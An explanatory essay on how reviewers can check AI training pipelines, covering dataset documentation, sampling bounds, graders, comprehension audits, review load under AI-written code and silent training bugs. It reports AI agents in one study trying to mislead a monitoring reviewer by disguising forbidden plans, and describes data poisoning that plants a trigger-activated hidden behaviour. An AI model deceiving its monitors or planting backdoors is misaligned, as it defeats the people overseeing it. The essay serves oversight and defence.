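A datasheet or data card is a standard form on which the makers of a dataset describe its origin, contents and limits. The obvious measure is how much of the form they filled in. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) applies this measure to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. In March 2023, only 30.9% of its 24,065 datasets had a card with anything on it. Among these, 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded had text in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. In the top 100, the section on biases and other limitations made up only 2.1% of the text. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that only 18% of a sample of 321 cards identified the source of the data. These figures are over three years old, and practice may have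 changed.

Documentation can also score well on completeness without helping anyone. Yang and colleagues' program checked for section titles with text underneath. The billing company could write "support tickets, cleaned" under the heading for source data and get full credit, without mentioning the filter that removed the "I don't know" answers.

A stricter test compares the documentation with the code. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods that make models behave better. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper on its method, including how it built the data. A monitoring model rejected the method if the code differed materially from the paper, or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the run. The share of descriptions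 that pass a check like this would be a better measure than the share of boxes with text in them. However, the checker has to expect some dishonesty. A later review of 1,601 methods found eight cases in which the agent had tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a forbidden plan.

### What a random sample can rule out

A reviewer can also read some of the data. If a share $p$ of the examples has a certain fault, the probability that $n$ random examples all lack it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after a clean sample:

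$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. If she reads 300 examples and finds no fault, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% have it. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects 0.1% of examples, she needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

At two minutes each, that is 100 hours of reading, or two and a half working weeks. A small dataset requires somewhat less reading. In the billing data, 0.1% is six examples, and reading about 2,360 examples is enough.

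The formula assumes that she recognises the fault whenever she sees it. If she spots it only half the time, she needs about 6,000 examples. The formula also assumes that she samples from what the model trained on. Olmo 3's recipe repeats some of the best pages up to seven times, so a sample from the list of documents would underrepresent those pages.

The larger problem is that faults far rarer than 0.1% can matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included a small number of harmful documents. The attack failed with 100 of these documents, but with 250, models of every size learned a hidden behaviour that appeared only after a particular phrase and that ordinary tests of the finished model could easily miss. The largest model learned it even though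 it saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

If the number of documents matters and not their share, the amount of reading grows with the dataset. With $k$ harmful documents among $N$, a reviewer has a 95% chance of meeting at least one after reading about $3N/k$. For $k = 250$ this is 1.2% of the data, whatever the size of the dataset. In the billing data that would be 72 examples, but in Olmo 3's pretraining mix of 3.87 billion documents it is 46 million, or about 770 years of full-time work at two minutes each. (Souly and colleagues didn't test a dataset that large, so the right number there might not be 250.)

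If a language model read the documents instead and wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, a person would still have to sort through 3.9 million false alarms to find the 250 harmful ones.

Simple counts work better for patterns common enough to stand out. When Ettinger and colleagues counted names in 57,819 chat examples, they found one role-playing character 1,284 times and several others nearly as often. They capped each character at ten. A reader might have noticed the role-play in a sample of 300 examples, but would have had trouble judging how much of the dataset involved the same few characters.

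### Billions of documents and 2,400 examples

In 100 hours, a reviewer could read 3,000 items at two minutes each. The table shows how much of the data that would cover at different stages of Olmo 3. The last three Olmo rows are for the 7-billion-weight version that reasons before it answers. The bottom row is a dataset from Chen and colleagues' study.

| Data | Items | Hours to read it all | Share read in 100 hours |
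|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.87 billion documents | 129 million | 0.00008% |
| Olmo 3 midtraining | 236 million documents | 7.9 million | 0.001% |
| Olmo 3 fine-tuning | 2.27 million examples | 76,000 | 0.13% |
| Olmo 3 preference training | 200,000 pairs of answers | 6,700 | 1.5% |
| Olmo 3 reinforcement learning | 105,000 tasks | 3,500 | 2.9% |
| Chen and colleagues' alignment data | about 2,400 examples | 80 | 100% |

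Two minutes is an optimistic estimate for much of this data, because some of the fine-tuning examples contain thousands of words of written reasoning. Repetition slightly reduces the reviewing work, since about 750,000 of these examples are answers to the same 47,000 or so maths questions, with 16 answers each.

The small dataset came from an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It could change only the training data. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. On an automated audit, that solution closed 65% of the gap between the early version and a perfect score, while the released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. For comparison, Chen and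 colleagues cite roughly 300,000 preference pairs for Tülu 3 and over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, two openly documented models.

One person could read all 2,400 examples in two weeks, so the review needs no sampling bound. But those examples are far from everything that made the model behave well. The early version had already been through pretraining and some supervised training on alignment-relevant data, and a reviewer of the 2,400 would see none of that. The agent also picked the winning attempt using the same audit that produced the 65%, which covered only the ten behaviours. To learn why these examples beat the other 50 or so attempts, the reviewer would also need the record of the search.

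### Graders and environments

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so the grader determines which text it learns from. The data recipe therefore includes graders and the environments that combine them with tasks.

A reviewer has to read different things for different tasks. For maths, Olmo 3 uses a short program to compare the model's answer with a reference answer, so she reads the program and checks a sample of the references. For instructions such as a required format, she reads the functions that check compliance. General chat makes up about a fifth of the tasks, and another language model, Qwen3 32B, scores each of those answers from 0 to 1. She needs that model's instructions, its exact version and a good sample of its scores, because the code around it contains as little information as the billing chatbot's grader did.

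Programming tasks need the most care, because the tests are the grader and a model wrote many of them. For several of the sources, Ettinger and colleagues had a model write a solution and a set of tests for each problem. They kept the problem if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and discarded the tests it failed. This removes bad tests, but it can also remove good ones. Suppose the model's solution crashes on an empty list, and one of ten tests checks for that. The solution passes the other nine, so the team keeps the problem and discards the tenth test. The grader would then give full marks to any program with the same fault. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with the nine remaining tests, so she also has to read how the team made and filtered them.

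The model doesn't learn from every task on the list. The team dropped tasks that the model already solved in more than five of eight attempts. During training, the code also skips any task on which all of the model's attempts get the same score. Which tasks remain depends on how good the model is at that moment, so a reviewer can identify them only from records of the run. Apollo Research wants assessors to see such records, but they are slow to read. Attempts by Olmo 3's reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens, or about half an hour of reading each. A reviewer would get through 200 attempts in 100 hours, and if all of them looked fine, a problem could still affect 1.5% of attempts.

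### Knowing the contents and knowing the effect

Even a reviewer who knew everything in the data might not be able to predict its effect on the model. Ettinger and colleagues took a development version of Olmo 3 that averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks and trained it further on answers from Qwen3 32B, which averaged 83.2. Olmo 3's average fell to 64.5, even though it was imitating a better model. They then paired the same answers with answers from a much weaker model and trained Olmo 3 to prefer the better of each pair, and its average rose to 72.9. A reviewer reading the Qwen3 32B answers would have judged them the same way in both cases. The researchers guess that Olmo 3 had already learned from better examples and had nothing left to gain from imitation. Whether a model has anything left to gain depends on its earlier training, which a reviewer can't learn about from the answers.

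The team doesn't seem to trust its own reading of the data either. It could read as much as it liked, but it still trained models to find out what the data would do. To choose maths data for midtraining, it considered 25 sources and tested them in more than 80 short training runs. It also tried five model-written subsets of a public dataset called Nemotron, of which one helped and four did worse than natural text.

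## Comprehension tests and review time

Asking a reviewer questions about a pipeline she has read, and checking her answers, tests understanding more directly than code scores and data counts, which describe only the pipeline's materials. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 54 studies in which people read different versions of the same code. Readers had to give information about the code in 40 of the studies, repair, change or write code in 15, and give their opinions in 30. In 37% of the studies, readers used only one skill, such as working out by hand what a program prints. A test of one skill can easily miss a misunderstanding, because each task captures only part of what a reviewer needs.

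### Predicting what the code will do

In an output-prediction task, the reader writes down exactly what a program will print, and the examiner runs the program to check. Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013), in *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, gave 162 people ten Python programs of 3 to 24 lines. Each program had two or three slightly different versions. Participants saw one randomly chosen version of each program, in random order. An exact match earned 10 points, and the right values in the wrong format earned 7 to 9. Participants got 1,007 of 1,602 answers exactly right.

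One of the programs loops over four numbers and prints two lines for each. In one version, two blank lines separate the print statements. Python ignores blank lines, but 59% of people who saw this version thought the second statement came after the loop, compared with 15% of those who saw the version without them. Experience made no significant difference. The two versions have the same cyclomatic complexity, and people generally rate code with blank lines as more readable.

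The same misreading could matter in a training loop. Suppose the billing chatbot's engineer adds a line that cuts the learning rate by 10%, meaning it to run once per pass over the data, but indents it one level too far, below a blank line, so it runs after every batch. A test could ask for the learning rate after 100 steps. A reviewer who thinks the line is outside the inner loop will answer 0.00002, the starting value, because the first pass takes 375 steps. The correct answer is $0.00002 \times 0.9^{100}$, or about 0.0000000005, which is so low that the model has practically stopped learning.

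Experienced readers sometimes misread code because they expect it to do something else. Another of the programs filters two lists, then prints the numbers that the original lists have in common. When asked for that output, 22% of participants gave the numbers common to the filtered lists instead, and people with more Python experience were more likely to do so. One participant explained afterwards that using the filtered lists had seemed like the logical next step. A training pipeline has many places where a reader could make this mistake, so the test could ask whether the code that counts refund complaints reads the support tickets before or after the filter on short answers.

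Output prediction can also penalise people for poor arithmetic. Participants averaged 7.1 points on a program that computes a product and a sum correctly, and 8.7 on a version with two wrong starting values. The faulty version was probably easier because it multiplies by zero, while the correct one requires working out 1 × 2 × 3 × 4. A test on training code should therefore use small numbers or allow a calculator.

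### Questions and explanations

In half of the studies that Oliveira and colleagues reviewed, participants answered questions about the code. For the billing chatbot, the examiner could show the reviewer a batch and ask which examples contribute to the loss. Suppose the code cuts off every conversation at 200 positions, and one customer's question is 230 positions long. The answer never gets into the batch, so the mask that selects answer positions is all zeros for this conversation, and the conversation contributes nothing to the loss. The examiner can confirm this by changing the loss at one position at a time and checking whether the average loss changes.

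It is harder to work out how much each of the other conversations counts. The code averages over positions, so an answer with 140 positions has seven times the influence of an answer with 20.

Reviewers can easily answer some questions without reading the code. Anyone who has trained a chatbot would guess that the loss covers only the chatbot's responses, and would get credit for that answer even if the code did something else. One safeguard is to give the same questions to a few people who have only the documentation. If they do as well as the reviewers, the questions don't test code reading.

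In 18 of the studies, readers had to explain what the code does. An explanation can expose a misunderstanding that the examiner didn't think to ask about, but someone has to judge it. Two people should mark each explanation separately and report how often they agree.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes oral comprehension tests for AI companies. The people responsible for a piece of research, much of which an AI system may have written, would explain it to independent auditors at short notice and without AI help. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work. Auditors would pick some of the work at random. If a tenth of the work would fail, 22 random audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure.

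Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional team whose software scores fine-tuning runs and promotes the best checkpoint. The team explains the scoring well. An auditor then asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the team leader says the software excludes it. The code actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so the software could promote a checkpoint from an unfinished run. A written test can include a follow-up question like this only if the examiner thinks of it in advance.

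The example was invented to show how an audit would work, so it isn't evidence that follow-up questions find more gaps. Nobody has yet piloted the audits at an AI company. The audits don't require anyone to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, so a team could pass and still be bad at predicting what its pipeline will produce.

### Finding faults and making changes

Readers had to find and fix bugs in ten of the studies. A version for training code could give the reviewer the readable but faulty loss function from earlier, with its logged loss of 1.7, and tell her that the average loss on answers is 2.0. She gets one mark for naming the line responsible, one for explaining the difference and one for a repair that gives 2.0 on the same batch. Separate marks are useful because she may recognise a common mistake without understanding the code around it. She also knows that there is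 something to find, so she will probably look harder than in an ordinary review. (Audits that insert faults on purpose are the subject of a later section.)

Eight studies had readers modify working code. The simplest version of this task for a training pipeline is to ask readers what would change if someone removed the mask. Removing it turns the correct loss into the faulty one, which the examiner can confirm in seconds on one batch. Asking how the trained model would then respond to customers would test forecasting rather than comprehension.

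In a harder task, the reviewer changes the loop to combine the gradients from four batches of 16 before each update, to match the effect of one batch of 64. The obvious solution, averaging the four losses, is wrong because batches contain different numbers of answer positions and the original code gives every position equal weight. For example, if one batch has 1,000 answer positions with an average loss of 2.0 and another has 3,000 with an average of 1.0, averaging the two losses gives 1.5, while the average over all positions is 1.25. The examiner can check the reviewer's change by comparing the model's weights after one update with those from a real batch of 64. They should match, apart from rounding.

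This task measures coding skill as well as understanding, and it may measure neither if the reviewer can use an AI coding tool. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which using AI impaired developers' conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging when they learned a new software library. An examiner who allows AI tools should therefore also ask the reviewer to explain the change without them.

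### Rating one's own understanding

The easiest way to measure comprehension is to ask reviewers how well they understood the code. Oliveira and colleagues reviewed 54 studies and found that nine relied on opinion alone, which they call a clear threat to those studies' validity.

Hansen and colleagues tested one such opinion. Before the experiment, most of their pilot participants agreed that a program was easier to read with its mathematical operators lined up in columns. This opinion was a poor guide to reading speed, since readers of that version took 112 seconds on average, compared with 108 for the ordinary layout. It had some basis, though, because those readers were less likely to do the additions before the multiplications.

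Self-ratings are more useful alongside tested answers. The examiner can ask how confident the reviewer is in each answer, then subtract the share of correct answers from the average confidence. If the engineer who got 12 of 20 forecasts right (60%) had been 85% confident on average, she would have been overconfident by 25 percentage points. A pipeline that makes reviewers overconfident may be more dangerous than one that confuses them, because a confused reviewer is more likely to ask for help.

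### A fair comparison between pipelines

Differences between readers can be as large as differences between pipelines, as they were for Scalabrino and colleagues' Java methods. The remedy is for each reviewer to read every pipeline in the comparison. Reviewers improve with practice and then get tired, so the order also has to vary. With four pipelines, A to D, four orders are enough:

| Reviewer | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
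|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each pipeline appears once in every position and comes immediately after each of the others exactly once. More reviewers can join in groups of four. This design doesn't work for comparing two versions of the same pipeline, since a reviewer would remember answers from the first version. In that case each reviewer should see only one version, as in Hansen and colleagues' experiment.

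A simple model for analysing the results is

$$\log \frac{p_{ijk}}{1 - p_{ijk}} = s_i + c_j + o_k$$

where $p_{ijk}$ is the probability that reviewer $i$ answers a question about pipeline $j$ correctly when she reads it in position $k$. The other terms stand for her skill, the clarity of the pipeline and the effect of the position.

The examiner should also measure skill with a short test on unrelated code, because the same feature can affect experts and beginners differently. Hansen and colleagues estimated that defining a program's functions in a different order from their use slowed readers with no Python experience by 21 seconds, and that this delay shrank by about 7 seconds for each year of experience. Years of experience are a weak substitute for a skill test, because each extra year of Python was associated with only 1.2 more points out of 100 on the whole experiment.

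The questions need to be equally hard for every pipeline, or an easy set will make a pipeline look clearer than it is. One way to approximate this is to ask the same questions about each, such as which positions count towards the loss, how many updates the loop makes and which examples the filter drops. The examiner should run the code to check every answer, even those that seem obvious, because examiners can also misread code.

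Small tests detect only large differences. If four reviewers answer 20 questions about each pipeline and get about 70% right, each pipeline's score has a standard error of about 5 points, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 7 points. A gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. With 16 reviewers, the standard error of the difference falls to about 3.6 points.

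### Lines per hour and defects found

Companies rarely test comprehension, but they often have records of how long reviews took. There is some evidence that reviewers find more defects when they work more slowly. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two datasets, of 371 and 246 programs, from developers who followed a method called the Personal Software Process and reviewed their own work. The number of lines reviewed per hour significantly affected how effectively a review removed defects, even after controlling for the developer's ability. At the recommended rate of 200 lines per hour or less, developers reviewing code found more than half of the defects.

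At that rate, the billing chatbot's 200-line training loop would take an hour. An outside reviewer would probably need longer, since she would first have to learn what the author already knew. Finding more defects may also partly explain a slower review rate, because each defect takes time to find and write up. Past records include only the defects that somebody eventually found, so they may omit faults that quietly change a trained model.

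Reviewers also do more than look for defects. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments by hand. Finding defects was the main reason participants gave for reviewing code, but the reviews were less about defects than participants expected. The reviews also spread knowledge, kept the team aware of changes and produced alternative solutions. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that understanding the code and the change is the key part of reviewing. The number of comments is therefore a poor measure of the number of defects found, and a review without comments may still have taught the reviewer a lot.

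### Review load when AI writes the code

In June 2025, a mid-sized business software company set its engineers the goal of merging twice as many pull requests (proposed code changes) with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

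The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21% of all pull requests, and from roughly 44% to 31% of those that a person reviewed.

The company didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and engineers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The measures would be especially weak at detecting silent faults in training code.

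AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. This is elapsed time, which includes waiting, so it doesn't show that reviewers spent longer reading. But the AI-written changes also received about 9% more human comments, which suggests that reviewers gave them at least some extra attention.

Reviewers also comment less per changed line in public AI projects. Bodkin and colleagues examined code from 224 organisations and found that by June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand changed lines on AI-written changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. For changes with no detectable AI use, the figure was 46%. The line counts include automatically generated files, which may explain part of the fall. The typical regular contributor submitted about 17,700 changed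 lines in the second quarter of 2026, up from 6,300 in the first quarter of 2024. At 200 lines per hour, reviewing one such contributor's work would take 89 hours a quarter, up from 31.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on a survey and on interviews with 24 developers who do a lot of reviewing. It warns that the extra load can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers said AI reviewers helped with speed and quality, but survey respondents who used them did not report less difficulty keeping up.

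### Accuracy at a fixed time

A ten-minute review of the chatbot's training loop could mean that the code is clear or that the reviewer skimmed it. In the blog post *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang, a developer of the model-training library PyTorch, describes how both can happen. When an AI model proposes code that is hard to follow, ezyang tells it to try again until the change is "obviously correct", which should make the review quick and sound. But ezyang also notes that some engineers may submit AI-written code without reading it.

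Hansen and colleagues' blank-line experiment shows that time alone can be misleading. Readers of the version with the gap answered in 56 seconds on average, compared with 67 for the other version, but scored 5.9 points instead of 8.8. The difference in time may be due to chance, but anyone who measured only time would have preferred the version with the gap, which misled nearly four times as many people. All 27 studies in Oliveira and colleagues' review that measured time also used another measure.

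Dividing correct answers by minutes doesn't solve the problem, because it rewards haste. Someone who guesses at 20 yes-or-no questions in one minute scores about 10 correct answers per minute, while a careful reviewer who gets 19 right in an hour scores about 0.3.

A better measure gives reviewers a fixed amount of time and compares their accuracy, on the earlier scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Only the time budget $b$ changes in the reviewability function $R(M, r, b, Q)$. The examiner should assign reviewers to budgets at random and have them answer every question when the time is up. Testing the same person after 15 minutes and again after 30 would not work well, because she would learn from the first test what to look for.

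Two pipelines might produce these scores:

| Time allowed | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 30 minutes | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 60 minutes | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 120 minutes | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Pipeline A is easier to review quickly, but pipeline B is better for a thorough audit. If a heavier workload cut reviewers' time from 60 minutes to 30, accuracy would drop by 0.05 on pipeline A and by 0.25 on pipeline B. A second hour does not improve accuracy on pipeline A, so the answers reviewers miss may depend on information that isn't in the files, such as the scores another model would give.

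## Faults that change the model without stopping the run

Some faults in a training pipeline, called silent defects, change the trained model without stopping the run or raising an error. They are hard to find however long the reviewer has, because nothing about the run looks wrong. One example is the billing chatbot's loss function, which averages over questions and filler. Another is a training loop without `optimizer.zero_grad()`. A reviewer can find both by reading the right files, but other silent defects are in hardware or in libraries she never opens.

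### Why the loss still falls

In most software, somebody can compare a wrong answer with the right one, but nobody knows the right weights of a model in advance. The optimiser, which updates the weights, lowers whatever loss the code computes on whatever data reach the model, so the working parts of the pipeline can make up for much of the damage a faulty part causes.

The complaint predictor from earlier ($y = x_1 + x_2$, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8) shows how well this can work. Suppose a fault in the data loader replaces every overcharge figure, $x_2$, with zero. If the loss is the mean squared error, all variables average zero and the weights start at zero, the loss before training is

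$$\operatorname{Var}(x_1 + x_2) = 1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.8 = 3.6$$

As in the earlier example, training raises the weight on late bills, $x_1$, to 1.8, and the loss falls to

$$\operatorname{Var}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.8\,x_1) = 1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$$

The loss has dropped by 90% even though one of the two inputs is missing. A correct pipeline would reach zero in this example, but real data are noisy, and an engineer who has never run the correct version can't tell that 0.36 is too high.

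Some faults do no harm. If the loader had doubled the figures for late bills instead, training would have produced half the weight for them, and the predictions would have been the same.

### Where the faults are

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collects 88 silent training errors with known causes, mostly from GitHub bug reports. The user's own code caused 32% of them and the training framework another 32%. Mathematical operations and hardware caused 12% each, compilers 8% and other causes 4%. These shares are rough, because the sample contains only errors that somebody noticed, explained and wrote up. They still suggest that a reviewer who reads only a company's own code will miss many of the places where its training can go wrong.

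Real cases exist for every stage of a pipeline.

**Data loading.** In *torchtest2*, Gwardys (2026) describes a programmer's code on the forum Stack Overflow that shuffled the inputs and labels separately. In the billing chatbot, this fault would pair each question with the answer to a different question. The loss would still fall, because the model could learn the usual wording of billing answers without learning anything from the questions.

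**The loss.** In another case from the same forum, the code applied softmax twice. Softmax turns a model's scores into probabilities, and PyTorch's cross-entropy loss already includes it. With ten classes, the first softmax can at best give 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest, and the second turns that 1 into $e/(e+9) \approx 0.23$. The loss therefore starts at about 2.30 if the model rates all classes equally, and can't fall below 1.46. The model can still rank the right class first, and Gwardys describes the effect as slower training.

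Reinforcement learning has a similar weak point in the code that calls the grader. Suppose the chatbot writes out its reasoning before each answer, and the company wants the grader to see only the answer. One wrong variable name could send the grader the reasoning too. The run would continue and the scores would rise, but the model would learn to write reasoning that the grader scores highly. Anyone who later read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, as Apollo Research proposes, would be relying on text that training had shaped to look good.

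Weight decay, an optimiser setting, shrinks weights slightly at every step, which discourages extreme values. Engineers usually exempt some weights, such as the scaling factors in normalisation layers. In slides about their study, Jiang and colleagues report that the developers of BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, mistakenly applied weight decay to all the weights.

**Distributed training.** BLOOM-176B, an open language model, was trained on 384 chips for three and a half months. The software split large layers between chips and gave each chip a copy of the small ones. Gradient clipping shrinks unusually large updates, and a fault in the DeepSpeed library applied it to the small layers on the first chip only. The copies, which should have stayed identical, slowly drifted apart. The loss and accuracy looked normal. The developers noticed the problem after ten days, while investigating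 a different error.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced the fault in a small language model. Merging the mismatched copies into one model raised its test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

**Libraries and compilers.** PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, rewrites a model's code to make it run faster. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reports that a fault in this compiler kept an OLMo model from learning properly. A reviewer could have read every line the pipeline's developers wrote without finding a mistake. Of 296 high-priority PyTorch bug reports from the year to April 2025, 57 were about wrong results from compiled models. Li and colleagues tried five existing compiler-testing tools on a benchmark of such faults, and together the tools caught only 33.8%.

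Faults can also stay in a library for years. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, used a language model to adapt old bug reports into tests of similar functions. They found 31 previously unknown silent bugs in PyTorch, of which 74% were more than three years old. Comparing CPU and GPU results, a common way to test such libraries, would have missed 96% of them. Their definition of a silent bug includes slow code and misleading messages, so not all 31 would change a trained model.

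**Evaluation.** Gwardys also lists a case where code computed accuracy on arrays of mismatched shapes. PyTorch often stretches such arrays to fit instead of reporting an error. For example, comparing a column of 100 predictions with a row of 100 labels checks every prediction against every label. If half the labels are "yes" and half are "no", each prediction matches 50 of them, so every model gets an accuracy of 50%. A fault like this changes the trained model only if the team acts on the score, such as by using it to choose a checkpoint.

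### An average of averages

Gradient accumulation, which combines the gradients of several small batches (micro-batches) before each update, came up earlier as a coding task for reviewers. Engineers use it when a full batch doesn't fit in a chip's memory. The obvious version, which averages the losses, is wrong but looks like correct code:

```python
for micro in micro_batches:
    loss = answer_loss(model, micro) / len(micro_batches)
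    loss.backward()
optimizer.step()
```

Here `answer_loss` returns the average loss per answer token. Suppose one micro-batch has 10 answer tokens with an average loss of 3.0, and the other has 90 with an average loss of 1.0. The code's loss, on the left, is well above the loss for the whole batch:

$$\frac{3.0 + 1.0}{2} = 2.0 \qquad\qquad \frac{10 \times 3.0 + 90 \times 1.0}{100} = 1.2$$

The gradients have the same problem. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the average gradients of the two micro-batches, the loop uses $0.5\,g_1 + 0.5\,g_2$ when it should use $0.1\,g_1 + 0.9\,g_2$. Each token in the first micro-batch gets a weight of $1/20$ in the update and each token in the second gets $1/180$, so a token in the short answers counts nine times as much. The losses on both micro-batches can still fall, and the training curve looks normal.

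To correct the fault, the engineer can add up the token losses in each micro-batch and divide by the number of answer tokens in the whole batch:

```python
total = sum(answer_tokens(micro) for micro in micro_batches)
for micro in micro_batches:
    loss = summed_answer_loss(model, micro) / total
    loss.backward()
optimizer.step()
```

A test on artificial examples of equal length would miss this fault, because the two versions agree when every micro-batch has the same number of answer tokens.

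The number of micro-batches is supposed to be a memory setting. With the first version, though, an engineer who moves the job to a larger chip and processes all 100 tokens at once changes the loss from 2.0 to 1.2, and changes what the model learns. A company might want short answers to count for more, but that weighting shouldn't depend on the number of micro-batches.

The same mistake is possible when several chips each average the loss over their own share of a batch. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists two faults in which Megatron-LM, a widely used framework for training large models, scaled the loss wrongly and produced wrong gradients. One occurred when the chips processed different examples, and the other when they processed different parts of the same long text.

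### What automatic checks catch

Loss curves are a poor way to detect these faults, so researchers have built tools that look for more specific signs. Some need a running pipeline, while others need only a model or the source code.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues built **TrainCheck** after studying the 88 errors. It first records the function calls, the state of the weights and other details of training programs that people trust, such as official tutorials. It then tries to fit simple templates to the recordings, such as two variables always having the same value or certain calls always happening in a certain order. The order template can catch a missing `zero_grad()`.

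Most rules hold only under certain conditions, which TrainCheck has to work out. For BLOOM, it compares pairs of weights on different chips and looks for a property that separates the pairs that match from those that don't. The matching pairs belong to layers that the software copies to every chip, so the rule becomes that copies of an unsplit layer must stay equal. In the recordings, pairs that broke the simpler rule "all weights match" outnumbered the others by 38 to 1, so a program that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded the one that catches the BLOOM fault.

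During a real training run, TrainCheck reports any violation of its rules. Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step and missed the other two. The team chose the templates after studying errors of this kind, which may have improved that result. More convincingly, TrainCheck found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries, all later confirmed. The rules came from small runs of at most four chips and 100 steps, so a company can prepare the check with little compute before a large run.

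**TTrace** compares a distributed training program with a simpler version that runs on one chip. It gives both the same starting weights and data, runs one training step, and collects the intermediate results from each part of the model. If $A$ is a result from the single-chip version and $B$ the matching one from the distributed version, the relative difference is

$$\frac{\lVert A - B \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

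The difference is rarely zero even for correct code, because the two versions round numbers differently. To estimate the expected difference, TTrace runs the single-chip version a second time with tiny random changes to the input. In the two faults the team examined closely, the errors were around 100 times larger than a single rounding error, well above the normal range. TTrace can also feed correct inputs to each part of the model separately, which shows where the error begins.

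Jiang and colleagues tested TTrace on 11 known bugs in Megatron-LM and a related library, and it detected all of them. It also found three new bugs in the latest stable releases, and the chip maker NVIDIA confirmed them. These bugs had got past the developers' own checks and into production code that several large companies use or adapt for their own training.

TTrace took 54 seconds to find a known bug that made the model look up the wrong word representations. With the bug, the loss took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3% from that of a correct run. However, the team tested TTrace on models small enough to run on one chip. It also detects only differences between the two versions, so if both average the loss over questions and filler, it reports nothing.

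**torchtest2** needs only a model and one batch of data. Its 18 checks include whether one update changes every weight it should and whether each part of the input affects the output. Another check replaces the first example in the batch with the second. The outputs for the remaining examples should stay the same, since a model shouldn't use one customer's data to answer another customer.

This last check found a real fault in GCViT, an image model from a popular library. The model computes a summary of each image and copies it to several regions of that image. With two images and two regions each, the copies should be in the order first, first, second, second. The code used `repeat` instead of `repeat_interleave`, which put them in the order first, second, first, second, so the prediction for one image depended on which other images were in the batch. A reviewer could find this by reading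 the code only if she knew the difference between the two functions and the order in which the regions were stored.

Gwardys tested torchtest2 by inserting 2,561 faults into 191 models that had not been used to develop it. The tool detected 78% of the faults. A popular manual test, which checks whether a model can memorize a single batch, detected only 22%, because many faults don't prevent memorization.

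Results on real faults were much more modest. *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs* (Shah, Rahman and Khomh, 2024) reproduced 148 bugs from Stack Overflow and GitHub. Gwardys took the 28 PyTorch cases with working code. Of these, 13 caused a visible error, six weren't really bugs, and nine were silent. A test of the model alone could detect only three of the nine silent faults, and only three of the 18 errors that TrainCheck's developers had published. Gwardys could test five of these six detectable faults, and torchtest2 flagged all five.

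The tool caught 78% of the artificial faults but only five of 27 real ones, because most real silent faults were in the training loop, data pipeline, distributed training or framework. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the 88 cases in the TrainCheck study.

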